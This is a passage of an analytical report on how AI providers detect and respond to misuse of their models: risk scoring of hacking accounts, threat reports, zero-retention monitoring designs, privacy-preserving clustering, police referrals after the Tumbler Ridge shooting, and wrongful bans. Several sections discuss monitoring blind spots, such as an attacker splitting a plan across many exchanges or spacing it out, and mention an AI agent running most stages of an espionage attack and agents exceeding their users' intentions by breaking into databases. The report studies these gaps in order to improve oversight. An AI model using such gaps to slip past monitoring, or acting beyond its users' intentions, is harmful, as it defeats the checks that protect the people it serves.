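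They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which they call ARiES. It has three parts:

- the actor's threat profile, such as intent and technical skill
- the model's contribution to the harm requested
- the impact, whether observed or potential

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues instead add their three parts together. The table compares the two methods using invented scores, each out of 10.

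| Invented case | Actor | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who accidentally creates a self-spreading attack program | 0 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Criminal with working malware but no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Petty fraudster with modest results | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Multiplication ranks the petty fraudster first and gives the other two a risk of zero, while addition keeps them near the top. A provider would want to know about the novice because the model has just produced something dangerous, and about the criminal because there may still be time to act.

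Because the scores are added, someone with explicit plans who got almost no help and harmed nobody can rank above the fraudster, who has taken money. Such a person might score 9, 1 and 0, for a total of 10. Guru and colleagues accept this because they designed the score to measure how much attention a case deserves, not to predict whether an attack will succeed.

Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28 between skill and the remainder. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the remainder. The number of techniques an actor used was no better a guide, at r = 0.27.

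One espionage campaign illustrates why counting techniques doesn't reliably show how dangerous an actor is. The campaign used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk actors used more than 30. The spies stood out because they had connected an AI agent to hacking tools and let it carry out most stages of the attack by itself. ATT&CK has no entry for this, and Anthropic is developing separate signals for it.

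The weak correlations may partly reflect how accounts entered the sample. If unskilled hackers usually get caught only when they attempt something dramatic, the sample would lack unskilled people who did little harm, and skill would appear less closely related to risk than it is among hackers in general. Checking this would require data on the people Anthropic missed.

The best single marker of high risk was lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. The 54 actors who used AI for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample. The finding is somewhat circular, because lateral movement is among the activities weighted most heavily in Anthropic's scoring. A better test would use a score designed by an outsider, or one assigned by investigators who didn't know which techniques the actor had used.

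The study's most prominent result is that the share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. To explain the whole rise, detection of riskier actors would have to improve about 2.5 times as much as detection of low-risk ones. For example, if each half-year had 100 riskier actors and 200 low-risk ones, and Anthropic at first caught and documented 30% of both groups, the sample would contain 30 riskier actors and 60 low-risk ones, making 33% of it riskier. If Anthropic then caught and documented 75% of the riskier actors and still 30% of the rest, the sample would contain 75 and 60, raising the riskier share to 56% even though the actual mix of actors had not changed.

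To explain the whole rise, detection of riskier actors would have to improve by a factor of two and a half relative to detection of the rest. That is a large improvement for six months, though perhaps not impossible for a team concentrating on serious cases. A smaller improvement would explain part of the rise. Guru and colleagues also found that actors increasingly asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered, and less often for help developing malware and other tools. This is consistent with a real change, but it comes from the same sample, so it has the same weakness.

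A more capable model could also raise the scores even if its users stayed the same, because the scores include the model's contribution. The danger would still have grown, but the rise wouldn't show that more malicious people had started using the model.

### What threat reports can show about how common misuse is

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish threat reports, which draw on different evidence. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic covers what it calls its most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". The report relies heavily on what people did with Claude, which can reveal in great detail how an operation was planned.

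OpenAI assesses the actor, the behaviour and the impact separately, and it is usually cautious about impact. In the Indonesian romance scam, the scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and people who report to a boss may exaggerate. Its work on propaganda also shows that the amount of AI-written text is a poor guide to its effect. Some AI-generated social media posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none.

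An influence operation's internal reports can expose it even when its public output does not. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. A search for AI-written propaganda would have missed that material. But the Russians also used ChatGPT to write updates for their superiors, and Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

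Google has the widest view because it combines data on Gemini activity with investigations of break-ins at other organisations, so it can also find misuse of other companies' models. In one case, criminals had a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not believe they had used Gemini, but had high confidence that they had used some AI model, because the code was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity rating.

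The companies' conclusions have become more alike. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists gain any breakthrough capability from AI. By November, another edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a growing shift from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several AI agents. Anthropic had described much the same shift in September. Agreement between the two companies is better evidence than either report alone, though they share intelligence and may be watching some of the same people.

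Case reports prove that a kind of misuse exists, and they can set a minimum for its scale, such as the 25,000 people on the dating apps. They don't show how common misuse is, because they leave out the cases that nobody caught. The 832 accounts could be most of the serious cyber misuse on Claude or a tiny part of it.

The cases are also unlikely to be a fair sample of all misuse. Careless people get caught more often, and Google says it acted against several groups partly because they failed to keep their operations secret. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and use from those countries can itself trigger an identity check. Its investigators would therefore probably find more misuse from those countries than from elsewhere, even if the true rates were equal.

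A provider could roughly estimate its total number of abusive accounts by comparing independent sources of leads. Suppose its own tools find 300 abusive accounts and outside tips identify 60, of which the tools had already found 15. The tools caught a quarter of the accounts in the tips, and if they catch the same share of all abusive accounts, there are about 1,200. This estimate would be too low if tips and tools both tend to find the most conspicuous offenders, which seems likely. Anthropic names its sources of leads but does not say how many cases came from each, so outsiders cannot try the calculation.

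A provider could instead have people review a random sample, which would avoid the bias towards careless offenders. But the provider would have to sample whole accounts, or groups of linked accounts, and the reviewers would need to know what the customer was selling. Someone who read 1,000 random messages from the dating apps would probably have classified nearly all of them as role play.

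## Monitoring when the provider may not keep or read the conversations

A provider can detect a request split across several conversations only if it keeps some information from the earlier ones. Many business customers don't want it to keep any. A bank's prompts may contain information that could move share prices, a law firm's may contain privileged advice, and a hospital's may describe patients.

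Such customers often insist on zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and responses once it has processed a request. The provider can still check each exchange as it happens, and it may keep the scores from those checks. Anthropic, for example, retains its safety classifiers' results under these agreements. But saved scores are a poor substitute for the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* relates an example from an OpenAI manager, in which somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. IT staff often ask such questions, so the two conversations could each score low, and the scores would not show that both were about the same company.

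### The retention dispute of 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 and its other Mythos-class models for 30 days. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule affected organisations with zero-retention agreements because it overrode those agreements.

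Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the retention rule by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as espionage campaigns or hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and the system recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the records after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

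Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers generally accepted the case for monitoring but objected to another company holding their data, because they would have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff.

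In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it too, but called it "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. The next week, OpenAI announced that it would not adopt it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

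On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. This suspended, for those customers, a safeguard that Anthropic had called essential weeks earlier. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pushback from businesses.

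The safeguard may still have been necessary, since a company may accept some risk rather than lose its bank customers to a rival. But Anthropic had not made a precise case for it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that the company argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period" without explaining why that should be 30 days. Anthropic's case would have been more persuasive if it had said how many attacks were missed by checks on single exchanges but found through stored records.

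OpenAI began rolling out its system in phases on September 22. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic opened a public beta on November 23. The 30-day rule still applies to organisations with zero-retention agreements if Anthropic has not told them they are eligible for an exception.

### Where the records go

Suppose the insurer's claims assistant runs on Claude and the insurer turns on every part of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. When a clerk sends a prompt, the usual checks examine the exchange. The record then goes into cloud storage the insurer controls, encrypted with the insurer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They also look for AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into a database.

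When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses. The insurer's security team fetches it, reads the flagged conversations in the insurer's own storage and reports back to Anthropic. If the insurer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, that cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

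Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. A customer that chooses only customer-owned storage changes where its records are kept, but presumably not who may review them.

By comparison, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing appears to store less, and it tells the provider more. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, the system saves an exchange only when a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. The system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's storage, where the customer must leave it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location. After an alert, the customer gets the full details, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity.

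| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic), all options on | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI), with zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Where records lie | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if it turns on its own keys |
| What the software reads | A rolling window of traffic, of unstated length | Each exchange, then related exchanges; it stores those that a classifier refers or a sample includes |
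| Who receives the alert | Customer, as a Safety Case without prompts or responses | Customer in full; OpenAI as category and severity |
| Which people may read the conversations | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares them |
| How to contest a flag | Customer's team reviews it and reports back | Customer investigates, then may appeal by sharing evidence |

OpenAI also offers "Private Retention" for customers who do not store the records themselves. OpenAI keeps the encrypted conversations on its own infrastructure, and no human reviews them unless the law requires it. Under all of its arrangements, however, OpenAI keeps uploaded images that look like child sexual abuse material for manual review, because it has a legal duty to report such material.

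Storing only some exchanges protects privacy, but it could weaken the search for patterns. Suppose somebody spreads a plan over 200 exchanges that each look harmless, and the system stores a random 1% of such exchanges. On average it would store two of the 200, and about 13% of the time it would store none. It would store far more if its classifiers referred anything on a sensitive topic, harmful or not, so the result depends heavily on how readily OpenAI's classifiers refer an exchange, which is unknown. The length of the window in Anthropic's system is also unknown, and Help Net Security pointed out that without it, customers cannot judge what an attacker might hide by spacing out his activity.

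Neither system eliminates records. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argued that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping some information, and that zero retention only shifts the burden of investigation. The insurer now has to secure up to a month of sensitive conversations, pay for the storage and find staff to answer the alerts.

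### When the customer is the suspect

If a clerk's password is stolen, sending the alert to the insurer is probably an improvement, because the insurer can check with her and cancel the password within minutes.

The arrangement also helps when harmless activity looks alarming. If the insurer hires specialists to test its own network, their prompts may resemble an attack, but the insurer's security team knows about the contract and can dismiss the flag. OpenAI, which may see only "cyber" and "high severity", cannot tell the test from a real attack unless the insurer explains.

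It suits a dishonest customer even better, because the Safety Case goes to the customer. If the insurer's managers were using the assistant to defraud policyholders, they could ignore the case or report that they had investigated and found nothing. An otherwise legitimate customer could also behave this way. A bank has every reason to stop a thief with a stolen key, but less reason to tell its AI provider that one of its own departments broke the rules.

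Anthropic announced in September that flags go directly to the customer, and did not mention a copy for its own staff. It might still notice something, because the checks on single exchanges continue to run and it keeps classifier results under ordinary zero-retention agreements. But it seems to have given up the ability to read the conversations itself.

OpenAI's category and severity signal matters most here because a dishonest customer cannot suppress it, and OpenAI says it can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. But OpenAI then has very little evidence to act on. Precision can be low when misuse is rare, so a single alert would be a poor reason to cut off a hospital. Several severe alerts followed by an implausible explanation would be a much better reason.

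OpenAI can also obtain more evidence through what it calls Safety Retention. It can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then store the conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. A customer that was misusing the models would have time to stop or switch to another provider, and the new records would not include its earlier misuse. Safety Retention may therefore be more useful for preventing further harm than for proving past misuse.

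Both companies offer these arrangements only to eligible customers, which should keep out many obvious criminals. This restriction helps less when the customer is a software company whose product thousands of other people use. The wrongdoer may then be one of the software company's own customers, and the company has to decide whether to investigate someone who pays it.

### How far outsiders can check the promises

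Outsiders can't easily verify a provider's promise that only software will read the conversations. Encryption doesn't solve this, because a classifier needs readable text. Something must decrypt each record before the analysis, and a careless or dishonest administrator might be able to copy it then. Gogia thought the design was entirely feasible and saw verification as the hard part.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two technical ways to strengthen the promise: confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a program runs in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. Remote attestation lets the processor send a signed statement of which program is running, so a customer can refuse to release a key to any other program. Tetali lists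 appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because every change to a classifier changes the program the customer agreed to trust.

Outside testing can find flaws in a sealed system before it launches. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a system that Meta built to run AI on WhatsApp messages. One flaw could have let an attacker reuse an old attestation on a new connection. Meta fixed it by tying each attestation to a single connection. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed.

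Those 28 issues are a reason to audit the two monitoring systems as well, but no comparable public audit of either seems to exist. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its data rules now refer to one, but a white paper explains how a system should work without testing whether it does. Neither a white paper nor an audit would measure recall, the share of attacks that the system catches. To measure it, someone would have to run realistic planted attacks through a customer's account and count how many led to an alert.

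### Studying groups instead of individual conversations

Another approach is to have a model read the conversations and show analysts only what large groups of conversations have in common. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, works this way. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. Claude writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader topics. Clio discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the rest for private information before an analyst sees them.

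Unlike a classifier, which looks for predefined categories, Clio can find uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts writing spam to raise websites' search rankings, although the individual requests looked unremarkable. It also revealed mistakes in the company's classifiers, which had flagged harmless questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew.

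That accuracy is weak evidence of how well the tool detects rare misuse. A tool that hides small groups to protect privacy will also hide a plot by three people. Summaries can also leave out the details that reveal misuse. Clio might have put the dating studio's messages in a cluster with a name like "romantic role-play", alongside messages from legitimate companion apps.

In Anthropic's own privacy tests, Claude looked for identifying details at each stage and found almost none in the final descriptions. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Claude may overlook the same details it failed to remove. A minimum group size also protects a person less if somebody else controls most of the accounts in the group.

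Google researchers proposed a stricter version, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the output. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and let *M* be the analysis. For every set of possible outputs *S*, the analysis must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where a smaller ε means more privacy and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, then leaving δ aside, adding one conversation can make a given report at most 1.11 times as likely. The researchers' tests found their system more resistant to leaks than a pipeline modelled on Clio.

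The same formula shows why such a system cannot be the main defence against rare attacks. The guarantee protects attackers as well as everyone else. If five conversations contain the entire plan for an attack, they can make a report that reveals the plan more likely by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

Clustering is therefore better for learning how large numbers of people use a system, including how many seem to depend on it, than for catching a particular offender. It also requires access to the conversations. It addresses the concerns of customers who object to people reading their conversations, but a bank that objects to the provider storing them would still have to keep the records itself or stay out of the analysis.

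### Models that anyone can download

All these arrangements work only if requests pass through the provider's computers. With an open-weight model, the maker publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anybody with suitable hardware can run a copy. The maker sees no prompts, accounts or payments from those copies, so it can't flag a conversation or close an account. The maker may forbid fraud in its licence, but will usually learn of a breach only if somebody else discovers it.

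Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can do some of the detection by running its own classifiers and linking its customers' accounts, much as OpenAI or Anthropic would. If the company has promised not to keep customers' data, it faces the same conflict. A company that only rents out computers, leaving customers to install the model themselves, may see little more than how heavily the machines are being used.

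If the insurer ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would hold every record and nobody outside could read them. This may appeal to the customers who rejected Anthropic's 30-day rule. If the insurer had built its own monitoring, it could investigate a clerk's stolen password as well as before. Without that monitoring, it would get no alert, since no provider would be watching. If the insurer's managers were the wrongdoers, no outside company would receive even the category and severity of the misuse.

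When a criminal runs a model on their own computer, no provider can see the conversations, so it is left to the victims to notice the misuse. For example, an insurer's customers may receive a letter asking for their bank details, and one of them may call to ask whether it is real. Investigators can sometimes tell that AI helped with an attack, as Google's did from the textbook-style explanations in a piece of attack code, but such traces rarely identify the person who wrote the prompts. Banks and email companies can still block the payment or the message without knowing which model was used.

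## From a flag to a ban or a police report

After software flags an account, the provider can dismiss the flag, ban the user or tell the police. A ban is a reasonable response to much fraud and hacking because it takes away a tool the criminal was using. It does less to prevent violence, because someone who intends to shoot people doesn't need a chatbot, and the provider can no longer see what that person is writing once it closes the account. OpenAI has published its procedure for such cases, and dozens of lawsuits now concern one user whose account it handled under an earlier version of that procedure.

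### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

Suppose a ChatGPT user spends several evenings writing detailed scenes of a shooting. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems first look for such content using classifiers, models that reason about the rules, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. When a system flags the conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and considers any pattern in the user's behaviour over time.

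The reviewer might conclude that the user is writing a thriller and dismiss the flag. If the user has broken a rule that carries a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal to OpenAI. OpenAI does not tell the police or anyone else about most bans, even those for violence.

Staff investigate a few cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply. They assess the overall risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It has described the criteria only in general terms, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given conversation would qualify.

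OpenAI has since added milder responses. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

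### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it. OpenAI later confirmed that staff had considered telling the police and decided against it (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026).

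On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people. According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026), she shot her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home, and five students and a staff member at the local secondary school. She wounded more than two dozen others, then killed herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account and gave that account to the police.

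On February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the company had not referred the account in June 2025 because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Under that rule, violent scenarios led to a referral only if there were also signs of a real plan that the user might soon carry out.

OpenAI had already loosened the rule by the time of the letter. Its criteria now recognize that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new protocol if it discovered the account today.

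This is a significant admission, because OpenAI saw the same chats in that account in 2025. Its reviewers may have applied the old rule correctly, in which case the rule itself was at fault. But the statement is easy to make now that everyone knows the outcome. To judge the new rule, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts it sends to the police, and how many of those belong to people who would never hurt anyone.

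The plaintiffs suing OpenAI give a different account. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Canadian police and that the company rejected the recommendation twice. The complaint also alleges that concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation influenced the decision. OpenAI denies this, and denies that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved. If the investigators did recommend a referral, people who knew the case thought it serious enough to report even in 2025, and a better-worded rule might not have changed the outcome. The court has not ruled on these claims and will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on February 11, 2027.

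The second account was a different failure. It stayed open because OpenAI's system for finding banned users who return missed her, not because anyone at the company decided to leave it open. O'Leary did not explain why the system missed her, but she promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags violence. A looser referral rule would not have helped, because it affects only accounts that reach a reviewer.

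OpenAI's failure to notice the second account may have mattered more than its decision about the first. It banned the first account more than seven months before the attack, so any later evidence on ChatGPT was in the second. According to the complaint, ChatGPT sent its final message to her on the day of the shooting, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". If that is accurate, the second account contained the evidence of an imminent attack that OpenAI had not found in June. Her return after a ban for violence would also have been a reason to reconsider the first decision.

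Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI cites these figures in its defence as evidence that the chatbot behaved responsibly. But 1,800 refusals to one person are also a strong warning sign, and a monitoring system that added up refusals by user would probably have ranked her near the top. The count does not show how many refusals came from each account, so her second account may have produced few of them.

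Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A report from OpenAI might have led them to take her more seriously, or they might only have added it to her file. Altman later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police.

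### How likely an attack has to be

The right threshold for a police report depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user will carry out an attack, *F* the cost of reporting someone who would never have done so, and *M* the cost of missing someone who does. Reporting the user has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. Reporting is therefore better when

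pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful report, the threshold for reporting a user is a 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, chance of an attack. A provider that reported 100 users at that threshold would expect to be wrong about 99 of them, but by this weighting it would do no worse than if it had reported none. A provider that waited until an attack was more likely than not would be treating the two errors as equally bad, which few people would accept when the attack is a school shooting.

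This calculation assumes that a report always prevents the attack. If a report prevents it only a quarter of the time, the benefit of reporting shrinks and the threshold rises to F/(F + 0.25M), or about 3.9%. The police's earlier contacts with Van Rootselaar are a reason to think that a report is far from certain to prevent an attack.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *p* with any precision for a particular user. Very few people commit such attacks, so there is little evidence about how attackers talk to chatbots beforehand. It is also hard to check whether a referral was correct. If officers visit a user and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or frightened someone who was never going to hurt anybody.

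As with misuse in general, most flags are false because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT has 500 million users and that 50 of them will carry out a serious attack within a year. The odds that a random user is one of them are then about 1 to 10 million. For a user to reach the 1% threshold, the evidence against them has to be about 100,000 times as common among attackers as among everyone else.

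Violent writing is much less distinctive than that. Suppose half of the attackers write graphic descriptions of shootings, and so does one in every 1,000 other users, perhaps because they write fiction or can't stop thinking about something in the news. A flag for such descriptions would multiply the odds that a user is a future attacker by 500, but only to 1 to 20,000. Reviewers would receive 25 future attackers along with about 500,000 other people. To justify referring any one of them at the 1% threshold, reviewers would need further evidence that raised the odds by another factor of 200.

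At ten minutes per case, reviewing those 500,000 accounts would take about 46 people a year of full-time work, and the accounts cover only one kind of violence. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. A company with too few reviewers can set its software to flag fewer accounts, which means missing more attackers, or it can spend less time on each case. Hurried reviewers would struggle to find the extra evidence that distinguishes an attacker from a novelist.

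### What is known about the referrals

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI did not give a total for any earlier quarter, so nobody can tell whether the new rule has led to more referrals. OpenAI also did not say which countries the reports went to, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests.

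It would also help to know how many cases OpenAI investigated and decided not to refer. Suppose there were 200 such users. If each had a 1% chance of attacking, about two would go on to attack. If the average chance were 20%, about 40 would, and OpenAI would probably be leaving many dangerous users unreported. The information OpenAI has published is consistent with either rate.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked as support to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Brazilian authorities accused the farmer of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with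 an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

The Brazilian case is good evidence that a referral can cross borders and reach someone with the power to act, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI prevented a murder. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That could matter a great deal, because a violent message means something different if the chatbot had just invited the user to continue a story. The dates suggest he was arrested in June, so this referral was probably not among the 200 from the third quarter.

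OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful addition would be what the police found when they followed up on referrals. A provider may not always learn this, but even a sample of outcomes would be better evidence of the referrals' precision than their total number.

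### Whether to refer more people

The main argument for more referrals is that the provider and the police hold different evidence. OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's violent scenarios and the police had the history of their own visits, and each may have looked inconclusive alone. OpenAI cannot search police files, so a referral is the only way to combine them. Officers might be alarmed by a report about someone they already know, even if the same report would be weak evidence against a stranger.

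The main harm falls on people who were never dangerous. A police visit can humiliate them, and it can turn violent if officers expect a gunman and find somebody in a mental health crisis. In a country where the police mistreat suspects or punish dissent, *F* could be many times larger than in Canada. A single worldwide threshold would therefore be hard to defend, but a provider that set a different threshold for each country would have to judge the police forces it reports to.

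Privacy is a separate objection, since a search for the rare attacker exposes many other people's conversations to reviewers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. A user who hears about this may not care whether a stranger read the conversation to improve a model or to catch a criminal.

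People in distress may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Someone troubled by violent thoughts they don't want to act on would then miss any advice to seek help, and OpenAI would lose the warning signs it relies on. This is plausible, but there seems to be no good measurement of how many people would stop confiding, or whether the dangerous ones would be among them. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar complained about ChatGPT's newer updates and wrote that she would use another AI model, after which her use fell by more than 90%. This is one person's reaction to what the chatbot would write, so it is weak evidence about how others would react to the threat of a police visit.

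Weaker evidence can justify a milder response. If an alert to a parent does a tenth of the harm of a wrongful police report and works equally well, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But the alert may be less effective, and some parents are themselves the danger. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could be notified when the user might need support. That contact would probably know far better than a reviewer whether the user meant what they wrote.

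The courts may change the threshold. In its motion, OpenAI argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It says more than 10,000 of Van Rootselaar's messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a similar defence in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

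Therapists have met their patients and can ask them questions, so the argument that AI providers should not have the same duty to report has some force. It is less convincing when trained staff have already read an account and banned it. But if a court made providers pay for missed attacks and not for wrongful reports, they would have a reason to report almost anyone who frightened a reviewer. A sensible duty would also have to include some penalty for wrongful reports.

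### Wrongful bans and appeals

A wrongful ban does less harm than a wrongful police report, but it can still take away somebody's livelihood. Some well-documented recent cases come from Facebook and Instagram, where Meta also uses AI to detect rule-breaking. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review.

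Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned her over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta's employees, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. If the hackers had posted the material, reviewing it again would only have confirmed the ban. Meta needed evidence about who was using the accounts. The insurer's clerk could be in the same position if her provider closed her account because of the letters the thief wrote.

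More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta says that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools were responsible for the five bans the Times had raised. The first figure may well be true, but people would still need a working appeal process. If human staff would have wrongly banned 1,000 people, the new tools would still wrongly ban 870. An AI system that reviews its own decisions, or those of a similar system, is likely to repeat many of the original errors.

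OpenAI says it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome, but its description of the procedure does not include how many users appeal or how many win. A low success rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that the appeals were poor. To find out, a provider could give new reviewers a random sample of banned accounts mixed with accounts that were never banned, without telling them which had been banned. The sample should include users who never appealed, since some people who lose an account unfairly will open another one, and the provider may then count them as repeat offenders.

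## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance when the right answer is known

Measuring over-reliance requires knowing when the advice was wrong. Researchers know this for every case in an experiment they design, and an operator can find out for some cases in everyday work.

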